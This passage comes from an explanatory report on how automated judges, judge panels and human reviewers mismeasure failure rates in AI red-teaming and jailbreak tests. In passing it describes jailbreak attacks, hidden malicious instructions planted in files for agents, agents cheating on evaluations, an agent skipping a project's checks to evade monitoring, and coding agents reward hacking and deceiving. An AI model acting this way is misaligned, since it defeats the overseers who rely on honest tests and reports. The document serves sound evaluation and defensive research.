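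Judge errors also changed which attack looked best. Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest uncorrected rate fell to last place after this correction. That attack can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

The published description of the data contradicts itself. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The share of StrongREJECT's flags that were false alarms was 78% if the counts are right, but only 22% if the percentages are. The percentages are probably swapped, because Schwinn and colleagues also report that higher harm scores were progressively less common, which fits the counts. The total also appears once as 6,442, although the two groups add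 up to 6,642.

The headline finding covers only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, because people labeled no others. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. In the worked example, suppose a second judge guesses at random on the 377 flagged transcripts and calls all the others harmless. It would be right on about 50% of the flagged transcripts but about 98% of all 10,000.

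The calculation shows that a judge can have near-chance accuracy on flagged responses and still reach 98% accuracy overall, although a judge that never flagged anything would score 99%. Selecting cases by an earlier flag also produces verification bias. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since the labelers counted willingness to comply while some judges test for usable harmful content.

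Judges score much better in tests that include unflagged responses. The HarmBench classifier was right on 88% of 400 responses in Mu's study and 90% of the time in Gao's, so judges are not generally as unreliable as a coin flip. However, Schwinn and colleagues show that a second judge may be almost useless for deciding which of the first judge's flags are real.

### Repeated attempts and attacks that learn from the judge

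Even an accurate flagger can produce a high failure rate if testers make many attempts at each request and count the request as failed when any attempt is flagged. With a 1% false positive rate and 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so a model that never fails would appear to fail on nearly two thirds of the requests.

| False positive rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
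|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99% |

False alarms are not fully independent, since similar responses tend to cause the same mistake. In the most extreme case, the same 1% of requests would cause a false alarm on every attempt and the rest never would, so only 1% would be affected however many attempts the tester made. Most real tests probably fall somewhere between 1% and 63%.

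False alarms can outnumber real failures. Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 attempts, and the flagger catches 80% of failures with a 1% false positive rate. After 100 independent attempts per request, about 66% of requests have at least one flag, but the model has failed on fewer than 10% of all requests. If the tester stops at the first flag, that flag marks a real failure only about 7% of the time.

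Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. At the 21% precision in the worked example, and again assuming independence, the chance that at least one flag is real rises to about 70% with five flags and 91% with ten. For the same reason, their correction, which multiplies the success rate by precision, works for an attack that stops at its first flag but can understate the success of one that collects several flags per request.

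Attacks that use a judge's scores to choose what to try next can collect errors even faster. The search keeps the highest-scoring responses, which may be harmful or may be wrongly scored as harmful. If the target model rarely fails, wrongly scored responses may be easier to find than harmful ones. The search then drifts toward the judge's errors, even though nobody designed it to fool the judge.

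Schwinn and colleagues found some evidence that automated flagging inflates failure rates. As attacks progressed, human ratings of harmfulness did not clearly increase. However, people rated only flagged responses, so the ratings started fairly high and had less room to rise.

In Franco's tests of Anthropic's models, a fast scorer guided the attacks, and a panel of other judge models later reviewed the responses it had flagged. Against Opus 4.8, the panel upheld only 15.5% of the flags from an attack that could refine its prompt up to 12 times in each of eight parallel streams and stopped early when the scorer reported success. The panel upheld 55.2% of the flags from an attack that rewrote the request once and received no feedback.

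Guiding an attack with a judge's feedback doesn't always produce many false flags. The panel upheld 54.4% of flags from another guided attack on Opus 4.8, but 93.8% when Franco used the same attack on Fable 5.1. A different model scored the Fable 5.1 tests, so the quality of the scorer may matter as much as the use of feedback. Testers can reduce the problem by using one judge to guide the attack and another to measure its success, though mistakes that both judges make will remain.

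### False differences between models

Using the same flagger on every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail 50% of the time. The flagger is right on 80% of each model's responses, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
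| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge catches more of Model B's real failures than the other model's, but it also raises more false alarms on Model B's harmless responses. Both differences raise Model B's measured failure rate, so it looks considerably less safe even though the two models fail equally often. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each model would not reveal the problem, because the extra failures it catches offset the extra false alarms.

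Uneven errors also occur in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a keyword rule and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, an error that was rare with other models. Response length may also matter. HarmBench reports that measured success rates fell as target models produced more text, which could reflect changes in the judge's accuracy. Other researchers have found that judge models can favor their own output.

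Timm and colleagues found that false positive rates differed between models even with their strict evaluators. The rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for each of the other three.

A gap of two percentage points between a flagger's false positive rates on two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose each model fails on 1% of tests and the flagger catches 80% of failures from both. If its false positive rate is 3% on the first model and 5% on the second, the apparent failure rates are 3.77% and 5.75%, so the second model seems to fail about 50% more often. Even if the second model's true rate were 0.5%, half that of the first, its apparent rate would still be higher, at 5.4%.

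Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target model and, where relevant, each attack method. This can take a lot of labeling. If a judge wrongly flags three of 100 transcripts from one model that people have labeled harmless, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate on that model runs from about 1% to 8.5%, which is too wide to distinguish 3% from 5%.

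## Filtering flags before people read them

In the worked example, reviewers who read all 377 flagged transcripts would find almost four harmless ones for every real failure. Testers can save reading time by having a second, stricter automated judge check the flags first. With this two-stage triage, they can deliberately make the first flagger over-sensitive, because the second judge can discard false alarms but can't recover failures that the flagger missed.

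Suppose the second judge confirms 90% of the real failures it receives (a sensitivity of 0.90) and rejects 80% of the harmless transcripts (a specificity of 0.80).

| | Real failure | Harmless | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at first | 80 | 297 | 377 | 21% |
| Upheld by the second judge | 72 | 59 | 131 | 55% |
| Discarded by the second judge | 8 | 238 | 246 | |

Reviewers now have about a third as many transcripts to read, and more than half of them contain a failure. But the pipeline is less sensitive overall, catching 72 of the 100 real failures instead of 80. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the confirmed rate drops from 0.80% to 0.72%, further below the true rate of 1%.

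### The rule for tests in series

Doctors use the same arrangement and call it serial testing. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases, notes that it is common in HIV diagnosis. A highly sensitive test comes first, and a highly specific one then checks the people who tested positive. The second test can be slow or expensive because few people need it. The article gives two formulas for the combined result:

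combined sensitivity = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂

combined specificity = specificity₁ + (1 − specificity₁) × specificity₂

In the example, these give a combined sensitivity of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and a combined specificity of 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.994. The false positive rate falls from 3% to 0.6%, but the combined sensitivity cannot exceed that of the less sensitive judge. A transcript counts only if both judges flag it, so their order doesn't change the result. Running the cheaper judge first costs less, though, because only 377 of the 10,000 transcripts then go to the expensive one.

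An over-sensitive flagger is useful only if the next judge is strict enough. Suppose the tester loosens the first flagger so that it catches 95 of the 100 failures but also flags 10% of the harmless transcripts. The second judge now receives 1,085 transcripts and upholds about 86 real failures and 198 false alarms. The pipeline finds 14 more failures than before, but people have to read 284 transcripts instead of 131. To reduce the number of transcripts people read to about 135, the second judge would need a specificity of 0.95 with no loss of sensitivity.

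Both formulas assume that the two judges err independently. Among harmless transcripts, for example, a false alarm from one judge must not make a false alarm from the other more likely. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this a strong assumption. It is especially doubtful for language models, since a harmless reply that opens with "Certainly" may mislead both.

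A study of tests for a cattle and sheep disease, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, corrects for this by adding a covariance term, which measures how far the errors occur together:

combined specificity = 1 − [(1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) + covariance]

A modest correlation between the two judges' errors can undo much of the benefit of the second judge. Suppose the second judge would wrongly flag 20% of all harmless transcripts, but 60% of the harmless ones that the first judge wrongly flagged. The covariance is then 0.012, and the correlation is about 0.18. About 178 false alarms remain, compared with 59 if the errors were independent, and precision is 29% instead of 55%.

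Dependence between judges can also help. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a modeling study prompted by COVID-19, points out that when two tests tend to agree, the second catches a larger share of the true cases the first caught. Two similar judges would therefore lose fewer real failures than two independent ones, but they would also pass more false alarms.

It is better to measure the second judge on transcripts that the first flagger has already flagged, because its accuracy on an ordinary test set may be much higher. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges close to chance on such cases. A judge that guessed at random would discard about half the real failures along with half the false alarms. This would cut the number of flags from 377 to about 189, but precision would stay at 21% and overall sensitivity would drop to 0.40.

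### Averaging scores and arguing the other side

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, built a review tool to find agents that cheat on its tests. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three reviewer models read each transcript with a rubric written for that test. Each reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 for any cheating it finds, with a justification and the relevant message numbers. An average of 5 or more counts as a detection.

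Averaging can give a different result from voting because one extreme score can outweigh the other two. Scores of 10, 3 and 2 average 5, which counts as a detection even though two of the three reviewers doubt it. A single low score can also block a detection that the other two reviewers favor, as when 6, 6 and 1 average 4.3. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of judges for psychological safety, warns that averaging carries one judge's blind spot into the final score. If one of CAISI's reviewers always gave a 1 to some kind of cheating, the other two would have to average at least 7 for it to be detected.

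Much of the improvement in CAISI's tool came from giving the reviewers better information. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes starting with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for instance, every internet search. Staff then read the flags and narrowed the rubric. The reviewers also raised many false alarms on hacking exercises, where an agent has to find a hidden piece of text and can often do so in several ways. They became significantly more reliable when CAISI supplied the intended solution. They had also had trouble telling whether an agent had solved its task, so CAISI added the official score.

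Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms. In one set of tests, CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about a software vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. A reviewer applying the rule as written could fairly flag an agent for doing so. The new instructions allow agents to inspect the source code but forbid looking up detailed analyses or attack code. CAISI does not say how many false alarms each change removed, so its account is more useful for deciding what to try than for estimating how much it would help.

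Transluce used Anthropic's Opus 5 as its main judge and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a skeptic that checked every case Opus 5 rated severe. The skeptic had to write the strongest argument that the behavior was absent, weigh it against the original judgment, and decide whether to overturn that judgment. Transluce's staff reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric, so the skeptic's objections could improve the main judge as well as remove individual flags.

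The rubric contains an argument of this kind in its milder example of monitor evasion, where an agent skipped a project's automatic checks. A defender could argue that there was nothing to evade because no check ever appeared to run. Under the rubric, this defense fails because later output showed that the project did run such checks.

Having a model argue that the flagged behavior is absent counters the tendency to accept a flag because it sounds plausible. But this skeptic also reads the original judgment, so its verdict is not independent of the first judge's. The check can remove a severe flag but cannot add one that Opus 5 missed, and an overly persuasive skeptic would push the published rate below the true one.

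### Requiring four judges out of five

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used a larger panel of five judge models to review the responses that Franco's scorer had flagged. A flag counted as a confirmed failure only if at least four judges classified the response as harmful.

The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flags, depending on the target model and the type of attack. In the test with the lowest rate, the published counts imply that the scorer flagged about half of the attempts, while the panel confirmed fewer than 8% of all attempts as failures.

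Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20% of the flagged responses harmful, while the other four judges each called 58% to 67% harmful. Confirming a failure takes four of five votes, so when Gemini voted no, as it often did, the other four all had to vote yes. Without human verdicts on a large sample, nobody can tell whether Gemini was too strict or the others too lenient.

An earlier version of the study used three judges and required two to agree. One of them upheld 99% to 100% of the flags, so in practice a flag needed a vote from only one of the other two to count as a failure. For one set of 7,826 attempts against Opus 4.8, the old panel confirmed 901 failures and the new panel confirmed 667.

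Franco kept every judge's vote, so he could recalculate the failure rates under each voting rule. The table covers 15,652 attempts against each of three Anthropic models.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
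| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Fable 5.1 has the highest rate when at least three judges must agree, but Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 under the two most lenient rules. Those two gaps are under half a percentage point and could be due to chance, so the two models seem about level under lenient rules, while Fable 5.1 looks worse under strict ones.

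Moving from four votes to five cuts the rate by about three quarters for Opus 4.8 but only by half for Fable 5.1, so Franco's figures do not support his claim that it cuts every model's rate by a similar factor. He takes the widening gap between the two Fable models as a sign that Fable 5.1's responses really are harmful, but the gap could also arise because the strictest judge treats the models' writing styles differently. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that the same judge can make different errors on different models, which weakens Franco's argument that any remaining bias in the panel affects all the models in the same direction.

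Like the voting rule, the choice to count empty responses affects the ranking. An empty response can never count as harmful, and Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91% of the attempts, while Fable 5 did so for only 56%. When Franco left out the empty responses, the two models' failure rates for one type of attack were nearly equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%.

A change of scorer further complicates the comparison. One model flagged responses in eleven of the twelve test configurations, and a different model flagged them in the twelfth, a Fable 5.1 test. Franco says that the pool of candidates "differs slightly" as a result, but the difference looks larger. The survival rates imply that the usual scorer sent about 1,230 of 7,826 Opus 4.8 attempts to the panel, which upheld 667. The replacement sent about 730 of 7,826 Fable 5.1 attempts, and the panel upheld 685.

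The replacement scorer may have been stricter, or Fable 5.1's responses may have been easier to classify. If the scorer was stricter, it probably missed more real failures, and Fable 5.1's true rate is higher than reported, which would strengthen the finding that it is the weakest of the three under strict rules. Running both scorers on the same responses would show which explanation is right. However, the scorer also guided the attack, so changing it may have altered the responses as well as which ones were selected. The panel can't correct for any of this because, in Franco's words, it "filters precision, not recall".

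Franco also read a small random sample of responses that all five judges had labeled harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the requested material anyway. A judge or a person who saw only the opening would have wrongly rejected those flags, so a second stage needs the full response.

### When judges make the same mistakes

A panel works well if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges, each as accurate as the second judge in the worked example, vote on the 377 flags and err independently:

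| Votes needed | Real failures kept (of 80) | False alarms kept (of 297) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge working alone | 72 | 59 | 55% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 80 | 145 | 36% |
| 2 of 3 | 78 | 31 | 72% |
| All 3 | 58 | 2 | 96% |

The two-of-three rule does better than a single judge on both measures. But the two extra judges would add nothing if all three always made the same mistakes, and every row would then match the top row.

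Models on real panels seem to share many of their errors, so a panel adds less accuracy than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%.

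Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. People disagreed on many of the questions, which may explain part of the overlap, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

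Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger overlap among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. They were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The exact figures may not carry over to red-teaming, where the task is to decide whether one transcript contains a failure rather than to choose between two responses.

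Choosing judges from different companies does not solve the problem. Kohli's three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different developers, and Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between companies as within one. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. When Hossain's team added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones, accuracy on the safety pairs rose from 67% to 71%, because the small models made different mistakes. On a more general set of pairs, though, the three strongest judges alone were more accurate than the mixed panel.

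*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows the same weakness in judges of harmful responses. For several kinds of harmful request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but consistently contradicted the human labels. On responses that three judges all got wrong, the fourth judge's accuracy typically fell from just over 50% to 30% or less, well below guessing. Differing definitions of harm may again explain part of this. If every judge applies a different definition from the tester's, adding judges will increase agreement without bringing the results closer to the tester's definition.

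Judge models' errors can also lean in one direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judge models with clinicians who rated whether medical answers were appropriate. Measured against the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once, and the other three judges also leaned toward leniency. Accepting an answer only if all four judges approved roughly halved the number of lenient errors compared with requiring two approvals. This rule made the test stricter on the AI, whereas Franco's four-of-five rule made it more lenient because the votes were needed to confirm a failure. Anyone reporting a "unanimous panel" should state which verdict had to be unanimous.

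### What a panel can still do

Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a person should check the verdict, though agreement is only weak evidence that the verdict is right. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when they did not. CAISI used split verdicts to find unclear rules in its rubric. It still combines several reviewers because this reduces the effect of a single model's occasional random errors.

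Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes, and to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data. They also warn against counting each vote as independent evidence. In one comparison, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of responses. The difference was statistically significant when all 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but not when each pair counted as one observation.

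People who read only the cases where the judges disagree will never find the mistakes that all the judges share. A tester can add a random sample of unanimous verdicts, including unanimous rejections. The discarded flags are a good place to look. In the worked example, 8 of the 246 flags that the second judge discarded (about 3%) were real failures, compared with only 0.2% of the transcripts that the first flagger never marked.

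## Human reviewers: agreement, error and bias

The worked example has so far assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Real reviewers overlook lines in long transcripts and interpret the same rubric differently. If a second team read the 377 flagged transcripts, it would probably confirm a somewhat different set of failures and arrive at a different failure rate.

Testers usually address doubts about reviewers' verdicts by reporting how often the reviewers agreed. They can measure agreement without knowing the correct verdicts, but it doesn't prove the verdicts are right, because two reviewers can make the same mistake.

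### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of transcripts on which two reviewers give the same verdict. When failures are rare, it can be high even if the reviewers are bad at spotting them. Two people who answered "no failure" every time without reading the transcripts would agree on all of them.

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

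Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would be expected to agree if each gave the same number of yes verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two reviewers read 100 transcripts and disagree on five of them. Their kappa depends heavily on how common failures are:

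| | Failures rare | Failures common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 47 |
| Both say no | 93 | 48 |
| Only reviewer A says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Only reviewer B says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 91.4% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Suppose failures are rare, and out of 100 transcripts reviewer A marks five as failures and reviewer B marks four. They agree on 95 of the transcripts. By chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.4%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) = 0.42. Of the seven transcripts that at least one reviewer marked as a failure, both reviewers marked only two.

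Researchers sometimes treat a low kappa like this as a statistical artifact. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' written rules, found low kappas among its human raters and attributed them to most responses being compliant. It therefore compared the kappas with each other and did not interpret their absolute size. That explanation is reasonable, but a failure rate counts the yes verdicts, and the reviewers in the example disagree on most of those.

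Kappa is also unstable when there are few failures. If reviewer B had agreed on one of the three transcripts that only reviewer A counted as failures, kappa would have risen from 0.42 to 0.58. Publishing the four counts behind a kappa lets readers see how much it depends on a few cases.

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two verdicts would differ if everyone's verdicts were pooled and paired at random. The example with rare failures has 9 yes verdicts among 200, so the expected disagreement is 8.6% and alpha is 1 − 5/8.6, or 0.42 again. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of reviewers and with transcripts that some of them skipped. On a severity scale, it can also count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

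There is no natural threshold for good agreement, so a score of 0.71 could be called tentative in one paper and substantial in another. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents in a game, uses a convention that treats an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80 as tentative. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which also studies deception in a game, uses a scale that calls a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial".

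### How closely safety reviewers agree

Some red-teaming studies report only raw agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, reports 95% agreement for its rechecked labels. If about 22% of the rechecked responses were harmful, as in the full dataset, kappa would be roughly 0.85. That is good agreement, but the estimate would be too high if the researchers could see the original labels while rechecking.

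Deception is harder to label because the reviewer has to infer what an agent was trying to do. In *Four Bridges*, three annotators classified the same 24 runs with an alpha of 0.71. Merging the detailed categories into honest, mixed and deceptive raised it only to 0.76. One annotator agreed with the study's automated classifier on 96% of the runs and another on 75%, so a study with a single annotator could have reported either figure as the classifier's accuracy.

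*Lies We Can See* compared labels on 48 logs of a game in which an AI impostor tries to mislead the other players. Kappa was 0.79 between human labelers and 0.71 between people and a judge model. The model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but the human labelers still disagreed on some labels, so their labels may not always be correct.

Two reviewers can have a respectable kappa and still report different failure rates. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examined the reasoning of coding agents that had cheated. One person labeled 150 episodes without seeing the models' verdicts and found 24% of them deceptive. GPT-5.5 agreed with this person 87.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, yet it called 35.4% of the full set of 491 episodes deceptive. Chance differences between the sample and the full set are unlikely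 to explain the whole gap. Because there was only one human annotator, it is unknown how much the 24% would have changed with another person's labels.

Modest agreement among reviewers is an old problem in red-teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected almost 39,000 attacks on Anthropic's early models and had additional people review a sample. The reviewers agreed only modestly on whether an attack had succeeded.

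### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Low agreement can mean that reviewers were careless, or that they read carefully but hold different views. If a reviewer misses the line where an agent deletes a file, a second look should correct the mistake. But reviewers who disagree about whether an AI assistant should be allowed to send named patient data to a doctor may still disagree after an hour's discussion.

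Testers can partly separate careless errors from settled opinions by giving the same person the same transcript again some weeks later. Careless errors should often change on the second reading, while settled opinions should not. In an earlier multilingual test by government AI institutes, annotators occasionally reversed their own verdicts on rereading a case (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Some apparent disagreement between annotators therefore comes from individuals judging inconsistently.

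Majority voting handles careless errors well, because two attentive reviewers can outvote one who missed something, but it hides differences of opinion. Suppose 30% of a large group of reviewers recognize a phrase as an ethnic slur and the other 70% do not. If the whole group votes on 200 transcripts containing the phrase, the majority will call all 200 harmless. The published failure rate will be zero, even though 30% of the reviewers objected every time.

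With small panels, the outcome also depends on which reviewers are assigned. If three reviewers are drawn at random from the same group, the probability that at least two recognize the slur is about 22%. The tester would then report about 43 failures among the 200 transcripts, which matches neither the minority's view nor the majority's.

The DICES dataset, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues published in 2023, keeps every individual safety rating of its chatbot conversations, along with the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers can therefore check whether an evenly divided vote reflects scattered mistakes or a consistent difference between groups. In one part of the dataset, more than 100 people rated each of 350 conversations. Few red-teaming projects could afford that many reviewers per transcript, but even a team with three can publish the split votes alongside the majority verdict.

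### Seeing the machine's verdict first

Reviewers of flagged transcripts often see the flagger's verdict before forming their own, sometimes with a persuasive explanation. Experiments on other labeling tasks suggest that this can change reviewers' answers a great deal.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions by theme. Five people read each quotation, and a label counted if at least three applied it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, which they could accept or ignore.

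Without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels, the human majority applied only 40% of them. When people saw the suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The suggestions did not make people faster, but in most comparisons they made people more confident in their answers.

The suggestions also changed how common each theme appeared to be. Workers without suggestions found 4 of 200 quotations in which people based vaccine decisions on data, and workers who saw suggestions found 19. In a red-teaming study, a shift of that size would raise the reported failure rate from 2% to 9.5%.

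GPT-4 looked much more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against workers' labels that its suggestions had influenced. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Agreement among the workers also became a misleading sign of quality, because they had all seen the same suggestions and their opinions were no longer independent. All five workers endorsed only 8% of GPT-4's labels when working unaided, but 38% when those labels were already highlighted on the screen.

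The design of the review form also affects how many errors reviewers catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to enter corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so the two groups' overall accuracy was almost the same.

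A red-teaming form that requires a written reason only when the reviewer overrules the flagger could have the same effect and leave more false positives uncorrected. Requiring a reason for either verdict would remove the imbalance.

Some machine errors are much harder for people to catch than others. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers but only 31% of errors that could be recognized only by understanding the labeling rules. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. If these results carry over to red-teaming, reviewers will usually notice when a judge model misquotes a transcript but will often accept a verdict that misapplies the rubric.

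Neither experiment involved AI safety, and both used online workers. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists may be better at resisting suggestions. But deciding whether an agent sabotaged a project is more like interpreting a quotation than copying a number, so the larger effect may be more relevant.

### Two judges and nine languages

The problem that inflated GPT-4's score is called incorporation bias in medical research. It arises when the reference standard depends partly on the test being evaluated. For example, if doctors look at a new scan before settling a patient's diagnosis, the diagnosis will tend to agree with the scan, making the scan appear more accurate than it is. Unlike verification bias, incorporation bias can occur even if people check every case.

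In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how an international network of government AI institutes tested two AI agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some users made plainly malicious requests, and others made harmless requests that led the agent to a file or website containing hidden malicious instructions. Two judge models and human annotators then decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

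According to the report, the judges' verdicts were "available as a reference" during human annotation, but the organizers kept them off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. Apparently, the annotators could consult the verdicts but did not have to see them while working.

Human annotators and judges still disagreed often. Across the nine languages, the large commercial judge, Model C, gave a different pass-or-fail verdict from the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the smaller open-weight judge, Model D, did so on 23% to 41%. If some annotators did consult the judges, their independent verdicts would probably have differed even more. However, mistakes by the annotators could have raised the figures.

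The national teams also published separate figures for some languages:

| Language | Fraud, Model C | Fraud, Model D | Leaks, Model C | Leaks, Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

Several of these figures are too high to fit the overall ranges. The teams may have counted disagreements differently, since some analyses also included cases where a person and a judge chose different kinds of failure. This makes the languages hard to rank, but in every row each judge disagreed with people about as often on leaks as on fraud, or more often.

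Many of the disagreements between human annotators and automated judges were about what counts as safe. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, annotators called it a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. In other cases the judge misinterpreted the request. For example, the judges treated an instruction to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

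Human annotators and a judge can report the same overall rate while disagreeing on many tasks, because their disagreements can cancel out. The Japanese team's figures for one agent in English imply that the annotators and the judge each passed 88 of the 156 tasks (56.4%). But the judge passed 15 more of the plainly malicious requests than the annotators did, and 15 fewer of the tasks with hidden instructions, so they must have disagreed on at least 30 tasks, almost a fifth of the total.

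Seah and colleagues treat the human verdicts as correct when they calculate discrepancies. They report that annotators sometimes judged the same transcript differently, but their main results include no measure of agreement between annotators. Two teams' results on what appear to be the same English transcripts give a rough idea of how much verdicts can differ. Of 25 ordinary requests that carried a risk of leaking information, the Australian team reports that the weaker agent passed three (12%), while the Japanese team reports seven (28%). Both teams report a 44% pass rate on plainly malicious fraud requests.

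The network's earlier exercise, which Vij and colleagues describe, had lower discrepancy rates. The highest was 18.9%, for Japanese, and four of the ten languages were at 5% or below. Annotators in that exercise wrote their reasons whenever they disagreed with the judge, and this kind of extra work discouraged corrections in the emissions experiment. After feedback from that round, the organizers moved the judges' verdicts off the main sheet.

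The greater disagreement in the later exercise may not be due to annotators no longer seeing the verdicts, because that exercise also used different models and much harder cases, with agents calling tools instead of chatbots answering questions. Randomly showing the verdicts to half the annotators would settle the question cheaply.

### Rare failures and shifting definitions

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After many images without a tool, people tend to stop searching sooner.

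Reading a transcript differs from scanning an image, so the numbers may not transfer. The nearest equivalent is paging through hundreds of uneventful tool calls to find one unauthorized command. The risk of missing a failure should be lowest among filtered flags, where perhaps half the transcripts contain one, and highest in a random sample of unflagged transcripts, where the worked example has one failure in about 480.

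Rarity can also do the opposite and make people see targets that are not there. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became less common, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals. Warning people about the change did not prevent the effect.

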